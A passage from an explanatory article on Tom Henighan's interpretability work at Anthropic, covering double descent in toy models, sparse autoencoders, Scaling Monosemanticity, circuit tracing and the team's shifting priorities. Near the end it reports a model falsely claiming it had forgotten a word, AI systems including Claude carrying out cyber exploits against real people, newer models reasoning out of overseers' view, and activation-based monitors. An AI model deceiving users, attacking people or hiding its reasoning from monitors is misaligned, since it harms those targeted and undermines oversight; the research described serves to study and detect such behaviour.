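Between these two ranges, the plots were hard to interpret, and the test loss, measured on new examples, rose and then fell as the amount of training data increased. This is a form of double descent. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) analyses the better-known form, in which test error drops as a model becomes far larger than its data would seem to justify, although classical theory predicts overfitting. Double descent often involves errors in the training answers, but here the correct answer was the input itself, and the unavoidable error came from representing 10,000 features in two dimensions.

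The rise was small in absolute terms. The test loss peaked at about 1.01, and a model that always output zeros would have a loss of exactly 1, because every example has length 1. Storing five features perfectly would lower that loss by only about 0.05%. The experiment helps show how a model switches from one kind of storage to another, but neither solution reconstructs new inputs well.

Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions and found regions where either a larger model or more data increased the test loss. Longer training made this increase larger, and strong weight decay removed it. Both effects match earlier research on double descent.

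### Replications and a correction

Two outside researchers repeated the experiments, and the paper includes their comments. Adam Jermyn found the same three ranges, but his models began to store general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and their test loss reached 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and still found double descent, including with other loss functions. He published the details in *More findings on memorization and double descent*.

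Jermyn also found that changing the sparsity affected when the model switched to general features, but changing the weight decay did not. Models switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, which at a sparsity of 0.999 means about 10,000 examples.

He then repeated some examples within a large dataset. A rough calculation predicts when memorising one becomes worthwhile. With N features, learning a single feature helps on the T(1 − S) examples that contain it. Memorising an example helps with the roughly N(1 − S) features active in it, once for each of its R appearances. The benefits are equal when R = T/N, which is 3 for a dataset of 30,000 examples with 10,000 features. In a dataset of that size, an example that appeared five times took one of the five places in the pentagon and ordinary features took the other four, so a model can store both together. Jermyn's measurements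 were noisy, but they roughly followed this proportion when T/N was large.

Olah applied a similar measurement to a slightly more realistic network, which recognised handwritten digits and had 512 hidden neurons. A few training images had a share almost 100 times that of a typical image, and these tended to be strange outliers. He called the evidence that the network had memorised them far from conclusive, though he found that conclusion tempting.

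A few months later, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan corrected part of the paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. They had worried that the disorder in the middle range might be something other than superposition. They traced it to failed training, since a model with only two dimensions easily gets stuck in a poor solution. When they tried various learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Above about 1,000 examples, the better-trained models gradually moved from memorising single examples to memorising clusters of similar ones.

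At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Jermyn's figure of ten appearances is therefore the point where the original training procedure switched to features, and is little evidence of when features become the better solution. The correction also weakens the evidence for double descent in two-dimensional models, because the test loss had peaked where training was failing. But the team had seen the same rise in four-dimensional models, which were much easier to train.

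### From toy models to large ones

Researchers choose a toy model's features in advance, so they can check exactly how it stores them. Nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model. Toy features are also usually independent and equally common, while real ones often occur together and differ greatly in frequency. The experiments therefore cannot show how many features a large model stores or how it arranges them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but they were much less certain that the geometry would.

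An Anthropic study had already found strong double descent in language models whose training text included a small repeated portion. Henighan and colleagues left open whether such models also store individual examples in superposition, and they expected their account of memorisation to prove too simple.

Later evidence supports the assumption that features are directions. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello. They could recover the board position from its activations, but only with a nonlinear method, which seemed to count against the assumption. Olah suggested that the network might be using different features from the ones they were looking for. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear method worked if it classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

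Other work has limited how far the toy results apply. *Alternative Models of Superposition* presents toy models that break two assumptions people might draw from the 2022 paper, so whether those assumptions hold depends on how the model is built. Superposition remained a practical obstacle at Anthropic. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied connections that arise between features because they share space in the network. They consider these connections a central difficulty in moving from explaining single responses to explaining the whole model.

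Elhage and colleagues had proposed two main remedies for superposition, building models without it or recovering the features from an ordinary model after training. Henighan's team pursued the second. He co-authored a note on dictionary learning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, and the team went on to use sparse autoencoders to recover the features.

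## Interpreting Claude with sparse autoencoders, and Henighan's present role

Henighan led Anthropic's project to recover features from trained language models, taking over from Tristan Hume, who had run an early version. The project used dictionary learning, a family of methods that search for a large set of building blocks, called a dictionary, such that each item in a dataset is the sum of a few of them. Here each item is the list of activations a model computes for one token, and the building blocks are features.

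*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why the team gave up on building models without superposition. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. Suppose a text can be in one of four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the model is certain there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

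### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a finished model's activations as a sum of a few features. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations x for one token and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The list eᵢ holds the parameters that detect feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. With ReLU, a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant c:

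x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ and grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

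For example, let x = (3, 4), and let the dictionary contain the directions p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 3p + 4q, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5r, with a penalty of 5λ, so the penalty is lower for the description that uses one feature.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate feature strengths, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If the autoencoder uses r alone with strength f, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature's strength comes out as 4.5 instead of 5.

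Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They work out what a feature means afterwards, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most. More powerful dictionary-learning methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the language model could not extract from its own activations, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which is about as simple as one of the model's layers.

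### More than 4,000 features from 512 neurons

The team first tried the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and mainly studied one with 4,096 features.

One of these features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature, with a correlation of 0.91. Henighan produced the demonstrations in which the team held a feature at a high value while the model generated text, and the text fitted the team's interpretation of the feature.

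Larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and it casts doubt on the idea that a model has one correct number of features.

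To estimate how much of the layer's contribution the features captured, the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had removed the layer, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures don't measure whether the features make sense to a person, and the team found no satisfactory way to measure that.

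Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, repeated the core results on another small model. Many of the features he found were interpretable, but more than half were very rarely active. Almost all of these rare features detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a poor language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a useful one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Henighan is the last of the paper's 26 authors and the corresponding author.

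The paper's contributions statement credits him with leading the dictionary learning project. He also worked on the scaling-law experiments with Jack Lindsey and Tom Conerly, built the first prototype of the software that managed the team's computing jobs, and coordinated the section on safety-relevant features. Colleagues found those features, Lindsey led the steering experiments, and others wrote the text.

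The team took activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, halfway through the model. This list is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training the sparse autoencoders took less compute. The team also expected abstract concepts to appear near the middle of the model.

Training an autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of compute, so the team used scaling laws to plan it. The compute needed is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary therefore gets fewer training steps, much as a larger language model gets less text. The team trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two and found that the lowest loss, the best number of features and the best number of steps each approximately followed a power law in compute, with the number of features growing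 somewhat faster than the number of steps. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary, and extrapolated a separate trend to set its learning rate.

They trained three dictionaries. A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Features into which "San Francisco" split |
|---|---|---|---|
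| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 12 times as many live ones, because a larger share of its features were dead.

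Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and also in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about a thousand passages that activated this feature, and it rated all the strong activations as clear references to the bridge. Weak activations were less specific, and some were responses to other landmarks. The team had picked this feature because it was easy to check, so its ratings do not represent the whole dictionary.

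### Steering, and what it showed about safety

A feature that responds to a concept might not affect what the model does, so the team tested for effects by steering. They split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

One experiment used a feature for errors in computer code. The feature was active when a program in any of three programming languages contained the misspelt variable "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to other faults, such as dividing by zero. When the team set the feature to three times its observed maximum and gave the model a correct program that added 1 and 2, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they set the feature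 to minus five times that maximum and gave the model the misspelt program, it ignored the fault and answered 3.

The output changed in opposite ways, which is better evidence than a single change would be. But the team usually had to push features well outside their normal range to get a clear result, and at around 100 times the maximum the model produced nonsense. A feature's effect under steering may therefore differ from its role in ordinary use.

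The team also found features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. In one test they asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and it claimed it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the team set that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

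Templeton and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed "plausibly useful". A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal, so their presence does not show that the model intends to betray anyone. The team thought it more informative to ask when such features become active, and left that question to later work.

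### Missing features and the lack of a ground truth

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept that appeared slightly less than once per N tokens had a 50% chance of having its own feature. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

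Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. With their methods, extracting every feature from every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. They also pointed out that several broader features can together identify a specific thing that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

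More fundamentally, nobody knows what the right dictionary would look like, because a real model, unlike the toy models, has no known list of features to check against. The training loss is only an imperfect proxy for interpretability. When the team tried a different sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage, their standard measures improved but the features became harder to interpret, and they could not explain why. The scaling laws are limited in the same way, since they predict how to lower the loss but do not predict whether a lower loss means better features.

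Templeton and colleagues also compared some features with directions found by a simpler method, subtracting the activations for a few counterexamples from those for a few examples. They could not interpret these directions, and most failed at steering. But this was a weak test of the simpler method, because it used very little data. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries. A dictionary's main advantage is that it can find features for concepts nobody thought to label, such as internal conflict.

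### Circuit tracing and the case for ordinary neurons

In March 2025 the Anthropic team published two papers on how a model gets from one feature to the next, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which list Henighan among many authors. The team used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of the model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing existing activations. This let them trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

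Such work assumes that individual neurons are too tangled to use. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, challenged this by looking for the smallest set of units that could make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They set every unit outside the chosen set to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, making neurons as sparse a basis for this task as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

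Earlier comparisons had measured a neuron layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave sets of neurons about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. The researchers also reproduced the Dallas type of reasoning with neurons alone. Another advantage of neurons is that they leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

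The result does not show which units are easier to understand, because a behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each has other functions in other contexts. Templeton and colleagues had tested interpretability more directly by having Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use them to predict new activations. The predictions were significantly better for features on average. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. These findings are the best counterevidence to the neuron results in the team's own work, though they came earlier and concern a different model.

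More recent work has strengthened the case for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons from open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

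Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. His main example is an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. It does not contradict the proof from toy models that superposition can happen, but if he is right about large models, much of the original reason for using sparse autoencoders disappears.

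### Henighan's present role and the team's new priorities

A copy of Henighan's website archived in November 2025 lists him on Anthropic's interpretability team. The description may be older than the copy, because the newest paper on the page is *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A May 2026 preprint of that paper still lists his Anthropic address for correspondence, but the address may also date from 2024.

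Two of the team's major papers from 2026 do not list him as an author. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. This description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features. The other paper, from July, introduced the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. His absence from both papers does not mean he has left the team or the company, since he could be working on other projects, infrastructure or unpublished research, but it leaves his role after 2025 uncertain.

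Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

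One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions. Tools that translate activations into text now support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
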